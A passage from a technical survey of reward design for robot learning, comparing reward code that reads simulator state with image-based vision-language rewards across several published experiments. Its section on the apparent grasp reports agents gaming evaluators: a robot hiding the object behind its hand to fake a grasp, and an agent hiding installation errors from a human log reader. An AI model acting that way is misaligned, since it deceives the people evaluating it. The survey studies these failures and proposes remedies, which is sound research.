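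To save training time, the system also checks new reward programs against earlier choices and can discard any that give more reward to drivers the judge rejected. Ma and colleagues found that this check needed about 100 comparisons to be comfortably better than guessing. Each run collected at most 40, so the check probably contributed little to their results.

In both projects, the judge can miss whatever the images and data leave out. If RDA trained a robot to hold a steel block gently, the frames given to GPT-5 would look the same at any grip force. The component values in its prompt would reveal a crushing grip only if the reward program already measured force, so the designer would have to put a force limit in the success test.

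## What happens when the reward or the policy cannot see everything

Partial observability can affect the policy, the reward or both. If the reward uses simulator state and the policy uses only sensor data, the reward is still correct, and the difficulty is in learning to earn it. If the reward uses only camera images, it can score a failure as a success, and training will then favour behaviour that produces such misleading images.

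### Rewards the policy cannot sense

In a simulator, reward code can pay a robot for holding a cube even when the gripper hides the cube from the robot's camera. The robot has only its history h, the sequence of its past actions and observations, and the same history may fit a held cube or a missed one. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, write the reward from the agent's perspective as

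R(h, a) = E[R(s, a) | h]

This is the average true reward over the states the robot could be in, weighted by how likely each state is given h. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, so training has a well-defined target even if the robot can never confirm that it earned a particular reward.

Kaelbling and colleagues (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, explain that beliefs based on a correct model of the world match how often the agent really is in each state, so the formula doesn't reward an agent merely for believing that things are going well. A learner in a simulator doesn't need such a model, because the simulator gives the true reward every time and the averaging happens over many attempts.

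Suppose the gripper blocks the camera and each grasp succeeds with probability 0.6. The reward is 1 if the robot ends up lifting the cube and 0 otherwise, so closing the gripper and lifting earns 0.6 on average. Opening the gripper and trying again blindly gains nothing, because the robot lets go of any cube it was holding and the new grasp also succeeds with probability 0.6.

Now suppose the robot can check the grasp by swinging a small camera round, at a cost of 0.05, and has time for one retry. It keeps the cube if the grasp worked and tries again if it didn't:

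0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.79

A reward computed from simulator state can teach the robot to look even though the reward code has no term for looking, because looking raises the expected reward by 0.19. For a success probability p and a penalty c, looking is worthwhile when p(1 − p) is greater than c. With a penalty of 0.05, a robot whose grasp works 95% of the time should not look, because p(1 − p) is only 0.0475.

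The check helps only if a sensor can distinguish a held cube from a missed one. Without such a sensor, no policy can do better than 0.6. Similarly, under a penalty on grip force, a robot without a force sensor can only learn the grip that works best on average for objects that look alike.

Even when a robot's observations contain all it needs to work out a hidden state, reward may not teach it to track that state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer small hidden machines into an accepting state, for example by making the number of 1s in a string even. The agents saw every symbol, so they could have worked out the hidden state, but they got a reward only at the end. Allchin tested whether a simple classifier could read the state from each agent's network. In one class of machines, where no symbol merges two states, 86 of 103 agents failed the test. Most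 of those agents also earned little reward.

### Giving the hidden state to the critic

Facts hidden from the policy make the learning signal noisy, because the same history and action sometimes get a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. One remedy is to give the state during training to the critic, which predicts future reward. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues did this with a simulated Fetch arm in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). The policy, or actor, received only colour and depth images. The reward, like the critic, used the state, and was 1 when the block was close enough to its goal.

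They varied textures, lighting and camera position during training, then ran the policies on a real arm. The table shows successes in five attempts.

| Training method | Pick up a block | Push it forward | Move it to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic receives state | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Critic receives images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student copies an expert that receives state | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Five attempts is a small sample, but the gap between the first two rows is the largest possible. Baisero and Amato object that partial observability was minimal in these tasks because the camera clearly showed almost the whole workspace. They show that a critic given only the state can mislead the policy when important facts are hidden.

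The grasp example shows how. A typical learner scores an action by adding the immediate reward to the change in the critic's prediction. Once the small camera has swung back, checking has changed nothing physical, so a critic V(s) that depends only on the state makes the same prediction before and after. The score for checking is

−0.05 + V(s) − V(s) = −0.05

Suppose the robot checks for a miss in only 1 attempt out of 20, and always retries when it finds one. Lifting straight away then scores close to zero, so training makes checking even rarer.

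A critic V(h, s) that receives both history and state avoids this. It can value a missed grasp at 0.6 if the robot has discovered the miss and at about 0.03 if it hasn't. The average score over held and missed cubes is then 0.18 for checking and −0.01 for lifting. The difference of 0.19 is the true benefit of checking.

Baisero and Amato prove that the average of V(h, s) over the possible states equals the correct value for any policy and task. They tested a critic that receives both the history and the state on eight simulated navigation tasks. In two of these, the agent must visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven and which to hell, and only the agent whose critic had both inputs learned to do so. The agent whose critic had only the state was competitive on one of the eight tasks. On the others, it failed, settled on a worse policy or became unstable.

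A critic that receives only observations can also be misleading. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyzes a small control problem exactly. The agent observes and controls one variable, while a second, hidden variable also affects it. The best policy that uses only the current observation has a cost 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's. But the average training update settles at a different policy, whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best observation-only policy.

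The cause is the critic, which attributes the hidden variable's effects to the visible one and overestimates the curvature of its value function about fifteenfold. Giving the critic the full state removes the error, as does counting real rewards over more steps before using the critic's prediction. Memory of past observations did not help in Gözel's experiments. Six training runs that started at the best policy all moved away from it, although Gözel does not prove that they would end at the predicted point.

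*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves that giving a linear critic access to the state removes the errors that arise when different states look alike to the agent. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), no one has yet explained in detail why privileged information helps agents that learn a predictive model of the world.

### Teachers that never need to look

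Teacher-student transfer can fail when the student needs to look for something that the teacher already knows.

In the grasp example, a teacher with access to the state lifts the cube if the grasp worked and retries if it didn't. It earns 0.84 and never pays for a check. The student gets the same blocked image in both cases. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a perfect imitator in this position learns the teacher's average behaviour:

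student(o) = E[teacher(s) | o]

The student therefore lifts 60% of the time and retries 40% of the time, whether or not it has the cube. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6, the same as without a teacher. Letting the student control the robot while the teacher corrects it doesn't help, because the teacher would never check in those situations either.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent can learn only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the arrangement changes every time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The student opens one of those three at random and averages −2/3, although it could have received 1 by learning the code. Further training with reward may not fix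 this, because the student must first stop doing what it copied and then find the code by trial and error.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains an extra network to predict the teacher's action from what the student observes. The student mostly copies the teacher where this prediction is good and learns mostly from reward elsewhere. ADVISOR did better than imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two across a set of simulated tasks. If the student can't see the grasp, the reward could still use simulator state, and only the reward would give the student a reason to check the grasp.

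*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a grid-world task with the same problem. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells and moves directly to the goal. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so to avoid obstacles it has to keep turning, which the teacher never needs to do.

Imitation works better when the student's sensors provide most of the information the teacher receives. Text2Touch's students could copy a teacher that was given the object's pose, probably because touch provided some of the same information. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks and finds that the better choice depends on how random the hidden dynamics are. It also finds that a teacher trained with extra motor noise can be better to copy.

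### Robots that learn to search

*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* compares teacher-student training with its own method on a simulated arm that has to find an object with a wrist camera. The teacher was given the object's position and moved straight to it. Its student learned to head for the middle of the workspace and levelled off at 80% success, failing when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. The paper's own method reached 100% by learning to scan the workspace.

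That method, asymmetric advantage weighted regression, trains the policy to copy recorded actions with the weight

exp(A / β)

where A is how much better than expected the action was, and β controls how strongly good actions stand out. Critics with access to extra sensors estimate A, but the policy never receives those sensors' data. An action that brings a hidden object into view can therefore get a high weight even if the policy's own observations don't yet show why it was useful.

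The researchers also trained real robots, with object detectors supplying the privileged information. In one task, an arm had to pick up a piece of candy using only its joint readings and the candy's starting position. The arm started with 100 imperfect demonstrations and then practised for 1,200 steps.

| Training method | Grasped | Picked up |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful demonstrations | 47% | 41% |
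| Same method, no extra sensors for the critics | 71% | 55% |
| Full method | 94% | 89% |

The trained arm often went back to the original spot and tried again when the candy slipped.

In four other tasks, a robot used a wrist camera to search shelves and cabinets for a toy. When it found the toy, it handed control to π0, a general-purpose robot policy, to grasp it. The search policies learned only from recordings. The table gives the share of attempts in which π0 then picked up the toy, and the number of steps taken.

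| Search task | Full method | No extra sensors for the critics | Programmed search of every hiding place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, toy pineapple | 44%, 37 steps | 0%, 34 steps | 44%, 105 steps |
| Bookshelf, toy duck | 44%, 27 steps | 17%, 30 steps | 22%, 107 steps |
| Shelf and cabinet | 40%, 46 steps | 10%, 38 steps | 45%, 183 steps |
| The same with an extra hidden shelf | 50%, 43 steps | 40%, 67 steps | 30%, 297 steps |

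Privileged sensors helped in all four tasks. The programmed search is a stronger competitor, since it picked up the toy slightly more often in the third task and scored better on the search itself in the second and fourth. Its main drawback is that it is slow, and it also needs someone to list the hiding places.

Luo, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid to find and move objects in simulated kitchens. The reward was computed from the full simulator state, while the policy received only the humanoid's camera images and body sensing. The humanoid learned to look left and right when the object was out of view. However, the reward included a term for facing the object, so the result is weaker evidence that rewarding only the finished task teaches searching. A designer could not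 compute that term from the humanoid's images before the object came into view.

### When the reward has only the image

If the reward function receives only an image o, the best it can do on average is to predict the true reward. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is

r(o) = E[R(s) | o] = Σ P(s | o) R(s)

with the sum running over all states s. The probability P(s | o) is proportional to φ(o | s) × d(s), where φ(o | s) is the probability that state s produces the image and d(s) is how often the robot was in state s when someone collected the data. The camera determines φ, but the policy influences d. If the robot changes its behaviour, the same image can deserve a different reward.

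Suppose a reward network trains on a policy's genuine attempts to grasp a cube. In 60% of them, the final image shows the gripper over the cube, and 90% of those images come from successful grasps, so the network learns to give that image a reward of 0.9. The other 40% end with the cube visibly outside the gripper and receive 0. The policy's average reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which equals its success rate.

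The robot can also hold its gripper in front of the cube without grasping it. This produces the rewarded image every time, so the robot receives a reward of 0.9. Training favours covering the cube over grasping it, and once the robot has switched, none of the images comes from a real grasp. The reward should then be 0, but the network still outputs 0.9.

Averaging over hidden states did no harm when the reward was computed from simulator state, because the simulator returned the true reward each time and the average changed with the policy. Here the network stores an average from old behaviour and applies it to new behaviour.

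### The apparent grasp

Something very similar happened in an early project on learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward network on comparisons, as RL-VLM-F later did, but people made the comparisons by watching pairs of short clips. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

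The evaluators were people, so the mistake did not depend on a weak vision model. OpenAI fixed this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge distance.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of failure mathematically. In its model, an evaluator receives observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it maximises how good the behaviour looks (J_obs) rather than true performance (J).

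They prove that if a policy is best according to J_obs but not according to J, it must show at least one of two faults relative to a truly best policy that J_obs does not also rank as best. (The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.)

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the policy's performance by more on average, and the policy looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates performance by less on average, but the true performance is lower.

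Covering the cube is deceptive inflation. A robot that spent much of its time turning a properly held cube towards the camera would be overjustifying its grasp. The paper's own examples involve an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. In one, the agent hides error messages from a failed installation. In the other, it prints a long log that the person would rather not read, because the person might take silence to mean that it did nothing.

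In this model, the evaluator's belief doesn't change with the policy, just as the 0.9 stays fixed in the grasp example. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, but they call this case unrealistic. An evaluator who knew that the robot always covers the cube would give the image 0.

### Testing the remedies

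**Retraining the reward on new behaviour** is the obvious response to an outdated average. The table shows the results for the grasp example if every new attempt is labelled correctly.

| Share of attempts that only cover the cube | Refitted reward for the image | Average for covering | Average for a genuine attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
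| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Retraining lowers the false reward, but covering still earns more than grasping as long as the reward for the image is positive, because covering always produces that image and a genuine attempt produces it only 60% of the time. The table also assumes that the new attempts are labeled correctly. A person or model that labels them from the same camera image may keep calling them grasps, and the reward would then stay near 0.9.

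Retraining helps when evaluators can see the fault. Christiano and colleagues found that an agent given feedback only at the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Anyone watching could see this, so later feedback could correct it. DeepMind (2017), which collaborated on the project, presents repeated feedback as a way for people to catch unwanted behaviour.

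**More cameras** can separate real grasps from fake ones. Suppose a side camera always confirms a real grasp and misses a fake one 20% of the time. After refitting on genuine attempts, the reward is about 0.98 when both views look right. Covering then earns 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.20, while a genuine attempt still earns 0.54. But if the robot finds a position that blocks both cameras, covering earns 0.98, more than it did with one camera. The second view therefore has to be both different from the first and hard to block.

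Video helps if the robot has to do something it can't do with a fake grasp, such as lifting the cube. When the gripper rises, a cube that it isn't holding stays on the table and comes into view. The reward has to require the lift, because a video of a motionless gripper is as ambiguous as a single image. Christiano and colleagues found that simulated robots learned much more per comparison from one- to two-second clips than from single frames. They measured general performance on control tasks, so the result does not show whether clips prevent fake grasps.

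Touch provides information that the camera can't, but contact alone doesn't prove a grasp, because the robot could just be pressing its fingers against the cube. A stronger test would require contact on both fingers and a gap between them about as wide as the cube. The reward would then depend on estimated variables and be subject to their measurement errors. Like extra cameras, touch works only if it makes the reward's inputs differ between real and fake success, which is necessary for expressing any goal.

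A designer can also **model what the evaluator cannot see**. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard training had failed. It produced the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, the feedback fit several goals even with a correct model of the evaluator, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped.

**Occasional full checks** avoid some of this ambiguity. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing easy evaluations based on partial observations with more laborious ones based on everything. In the original grasp example, suppose a full check replaces the image reward with the true result. Covering then earns 0.9 × (1 − q), where q is the share of rewarded images that someone checks. Grasping becomes the better choice once q exceeds 40%. If the robot also loses 9 points for each fake grasp that a check exposes,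 checking about 4% is enough, even though genuine attempts sometimes incur the penalty by accident.

Such checks take almost no effort in a simulator, because a program can read whether the gripper is holding the cube. On a physical robot, someone has to move the gripper and look.

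## What direct comparisons show

Few experiments train policies on the same tasks with both state-based and image-based automatically written rewards. Researchers who work on image rewards often deliberately leave reward code out of their comparisons. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared VLM-AR3L only with automatic methods that need no privileged state, and excluded one method because it relied on privileged reward signals.

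### Four rewards in four domains

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison, covering four types of reward: reward code, embedding rewards, preferences in the style of RL-VLM-F, and direct scores, in which the model outputs a number for the observed progress. Where a domain had no named features, the reward code extracted features from images, as in VLM-CaR.

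The four domains were a set of five hard web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and RL-VLM-F's three robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, which involve a drawer, a ball and a cube to be swept. The agents received no other reward.

Preferences came first overall and were the only type that worked in every domain. Direct scores did almost as well on the web pages but fell far behind in NetHack. Embeddings came last. The results for reward code depended heavily on whether the domain supplied symbolic features.

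This ranking is weaker evidence for cameras than it appears, because only MetaWorld used images. In the other three domains, the model compared pieces of text, so most of the result is about preferences as a technique.

### What the extra information was worth

In a follow-up test on MetaWorld, Klissarov and colleagues separated the effect of the input from the effect of the extra help given with it. They gave reward code either images or variables for the robot and objects, and ran each version with and without the help. The help was an expert demonstration for the image version and background knowledge of the environment's functions for the variable version.

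| Reward | Model | Success without the help | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code over variables | Llama 3 70B | 0% ± 1 | 10% ± 3 |
| Code over variables | GPT-4o | 5% ± 3 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code over images | GPT-4o | 0% ± 1 | 79% ± 7 |
| Preferences over images | PaliGemma | 72% ± 8 | Not tested |

With GPT-4o, changing the input from variables to images changed success by 5 percentage points without help and 3 points with it. Exact values were of little use without the help, which raised success by 71 points for variables and 79 for images. The choice of language model mattered almost as much as the help, since GPT-4o scored 66 points higher than Llama 3 when both had variables and help.

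The three best results are too close to rank. If the ± figures are standard errors, as elsewhere in the paper, the 4-point difference between 76% and 72% has a standard error of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. A tie is also plausible because either input can express these goals. A program can read the positions of the drawer, ball and cube, and all three are easy to see in a picture.

PaliGemma is a small open model, and its 72% without any demonstration is the best argument for images in this experiment. But its results may have been uneven across tasks. Preferences from the unmodified model led to only 15% success on the sweeping task, so if the 72% is an average over the three tasks with that same model, the other two must have been close to 100%. Success on sweeping rose substantially after Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on about 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o, which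 suggests that image preferences also need extra information when the task is hard enough.

Several other differences make the comparison hard to interpret. The rewards came from different models, and a demonstration provides a different kind of help from a description of functions. The training settings came from RL-VLM-F, whose policies received exact state, so these policies may have received it too. The simulator also determined success from its own variables.

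### A comparison from 2026

In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) removed some of these differences. They trained policies with the same learning algorithm and settings on seven MetaWorld tasks and three tasks with cloth, rope or water from the SoftGym simulator. GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the reward code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the preferences for RL-VLM-F. Every result is an average of three training runs. In the table, MetaWorld figures are success rates and the last three rows are scores, where higher is better.

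| Task | Eureka | Text2Reward | RL-VLM-F | CLIP | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, average of seven | 76% | 74% | 57% | 5% | 99% |
| Press a button | 67% | 88% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Insert a peg | 67% | 33% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Hammer a nail | 33% | 32% | 73% | 11% | 97% |
| Fold a cloth | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.52 | −0.08 |
| Straighten a rope | 16.2 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 18.1 |
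| Move a glass of water | −38.8 | −43.7 | −36.4 | −299.4 | −18.3 |

Reward code did better on average with rigid objects, although the hammer was a large exception. Image preferences did better on all three tasks with soft objects or liquids. The hand-written reward also reads simulator state and nearly always worked, so most of the gap between it and the generated programs probably comes from the programs' formulas rather than their input.

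Three runs are a small sample. Eureka's scores of 67% and 33% are consistent with each run learning the task either completely or not at all. If so, one more failed run on one task would lower its MetaWorld average by almost 5 points. Eureka also had only 20 programs to choose from per task, far fewer than in its original experiments.

Ni and colleagues also kept RL-VLM-F's simplifications, including the transparent arm and the adjusted camera. Another was that all policies received the exact state as input, whichever reward they were trained on.

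In a test on a physical arm, the poses of rigid objects were estimated from printed markers, and points on the cloth and rope were tracked by colour detection. Each policy had 20 attempts per task. Eureka's policy opened the drawer in 70% of attempts and RL-VLM-F's in 65%, but with the hammer Eureka's succeeded in 0% and RL-VLM-F's in 35%. Image preferences kept the advantage on cloth that they had in simulation, with the corners ending up 4.9 centimetres from their targets with RL-VLM-F and 7.3 with Eureka.

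*CoRe* combines a reward program with an image reward and tests newer models for each on the hammer task. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the reward program's success rate from 54.0% to 54.7%, while replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the image reward's success rate from 49.3% to 62.6%. Supporters of image rewards predicted this larger gain, though the result comes from only one task.

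The newest image methods have advanced without being compared with reward code. Liu and colleagues compared VLMeg with five methods, all of them vision-language rewards. They used GPT-5.5 as VLMeg's judge and found that it was steadier across tasks than GPT-4.1, and that both were much better than a small open model.

*Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (2025) compares two ways of using images: VLM-CaR's programs and RL-VLM-F's preferences. Preferences did poorly on one set of robot tasks and gave more variable results on the other, which the paper attributes partly to the tasks' discrete actions. VLM-CaR could check its programs against five expert and five random recordings.

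Some comparisons of the two inputs also change other parts of the training. In *WorldArena 2.0*, a policy trained with the simulator's own reward rang a bell in 87% of attempts, while the best policy trained on image rewards inside a video model reached 75%. This gap can't be attributed to the reward, because the first policy also practised with the simulator's physics. Within the video models, where only the image reward changed, the three reward designs averaged 58% to 63% on this task.

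### Running costs

Reward code takes almost no compute per step, but finding out which program is good requires training policies. Ni and colleagues report the following averages over their ten tasks.

| Method | Hours per run | Charges for model use |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning alone | 0.97 | None |
| Eureka | 1.87 | $0.03 |
| CoRe | 2.15 | $0.37 |
| CLIP | 2.58 | None |
| Text2Reward | 5.73 | $0.02 |
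| RL-VLM-F | 6.72 | $0.79 |

Training lasted between 15,000 and 500,000 steps, depending on the task. Averaged over all ten tasks, policy learning alone ran at about 106 steps per second, compared with 40 for CLIP and 15 for RL-VLM-F. The extra time for RL-VLM-F is roughly 5 seconds per preference label, including training its reward network.

Twenty full training runs would take about 19 hours one after another, so Eureka's candidates must have had shorter runs or trained in parallel. Text2Reward's time is close to that of six ordinary runs, which fits its five rounds of revision. That time doesn't include the work of the person who commented on each round.

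Querying a large model at every step is still impractical. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured for Reward-Zero, scoring 500,000 steps would take 42 minutes with CLIP and more than 11 days with a model that describes each frame.

VLMeg queries GPT-5.5 at most once per attempt. It took 6.6 hours to run 300,000 steps, or about 13 steps per second, and nearly half of that time went to generating example videos. RoboReward took 5.2 hours to run the same number of steps.

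### Wrong formulas and wrong judgements

A reward program that reads simulator state gets true values, so its mistakes come from the formula or the choice of variables. An image-based reward can score an image wrongly even when the task description is good. Training exploits both kinds of mistake, but in different ways.

Suppose a program for the hammer task scores the use of the hammerhead and the depth of the nail, each from 0 to 1:

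R = w × head + (1 − w) × nail

A robot that drives the nail fully in with the handle earns 1 − w, while one that uses the head but drives the nail only halfway in earns 0.5 + 0.5w. With w = 0.2, the first robot earns 0.8 and the second earns 0.6. With w = 0.5, the first earns 0.5 and the second earns 0.75. Driving the nail fully in with the head earns 1 in either case, but a robot may never learn to do so if using the handle is easier to learn.

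Ni and colleagues saw this happen with an even simpler formula, a reward of 1 whenever the simulator's success test was met. The robot learned to strike with the hammer's handle, although the task calls for the head. They attribute the policy's success rate to these handle strikes, and report the rate as 60.7% in one place and 66.7% in another. The simulator's test therefore seems to accept handle strikes, so some of the other hammer results may include them too.

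Liu and colleagues report that RoboReward had difficulty distinguishing near misses from successes on a real Franka arm, even with the right instructions for closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking cubes. People had to keep intervening during training, and the success rate did not improve reliably. VLMeg did better in the same experiment. RoboReward had worked well on a different arm in its creators' tests, so its reliability appears to vary with the task and the camera.

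A reward formula stays the same throughout training, and anyone who finds a mistake in it can correct it permanently. An image model's errors depend on what the policy puts in front of the camera, so a model that judged early attempts correctly can fail later, as with the robot that only covered the cube. Klissarov and colleagues saw a related problem in NetHack, where performance collapsed when they tried to encourage exploration through preferences that came only from data collected in advance.

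The two kinds of reward make different errors, so each can correct some of the other's. CoRe chooses its programs by how often they agree with a vision-language model's preferences between short videos, then adds a learned image reward. On the seven MetaWorld tasks, the code reward alone averaged 83%, the image reward alone 59%, and the combination 99%. This did not require very accurate image labels. Across all ten tasks, the vision-language model chose the better video in 51.5% of comparisons and the worse one in 15%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

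### Designing a fair test

The most useful addition to the existing experiments would be a complete list of what each method received. The list for the comparison by Ni and colleagues would look like this.

| Method | Information about the environment | Other help | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Source code | Simulator's success score | Not used |
| Text2Reward | Source code | A person's comments, five rounds | Not used |
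| RL-VLM-F | Task sentence only | None | Arm hidden, camera moved |
| CoRe | Definitions of the variables | Success score for the first program; start and goal images | Arm hidden, camera moved |

A fair test would first give each method only the task sentence and the inputs it requires, then add source code, demonstrations or a better camera position one at a time. The MetaWorld ablation shows how much a single addition can change the results. The test would use the same multimodal model to write the code and judge the images, and would include reward code that uses estimated variables as a third method. Its budget would count every candidate program and every model query.

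All policies should receive the same camera images and joint readings, because those are what a robot will have. *DriveMind* (2025) and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which test both kinds of reward in simulated driving, already use the same networks and training settings for every method. The tasks need to be chosen in advance and include rigid objects, cloth and at least one goal that depends on force, since the choice of tasks can determine which kind of reward performs better.

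People should judge success from video without knowing which reward trained the policy. They need at least one view that the image reward did not have, because the same misleading image may otherwise fool them too. To judge force, they also need a sensor reading. The simulator's success result is worth reporting separately, because disagreements between it and the human judgments, such as those over the handle strikes, reveal faults in the test.

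Comparisons also need more training runs. With ten runs per method, the best results in the MetaWorld ablation had standard errors of about 7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points between runs. For a 10-point difference between methods to be twice its standard error, each method would need about 40 runs per comparison.
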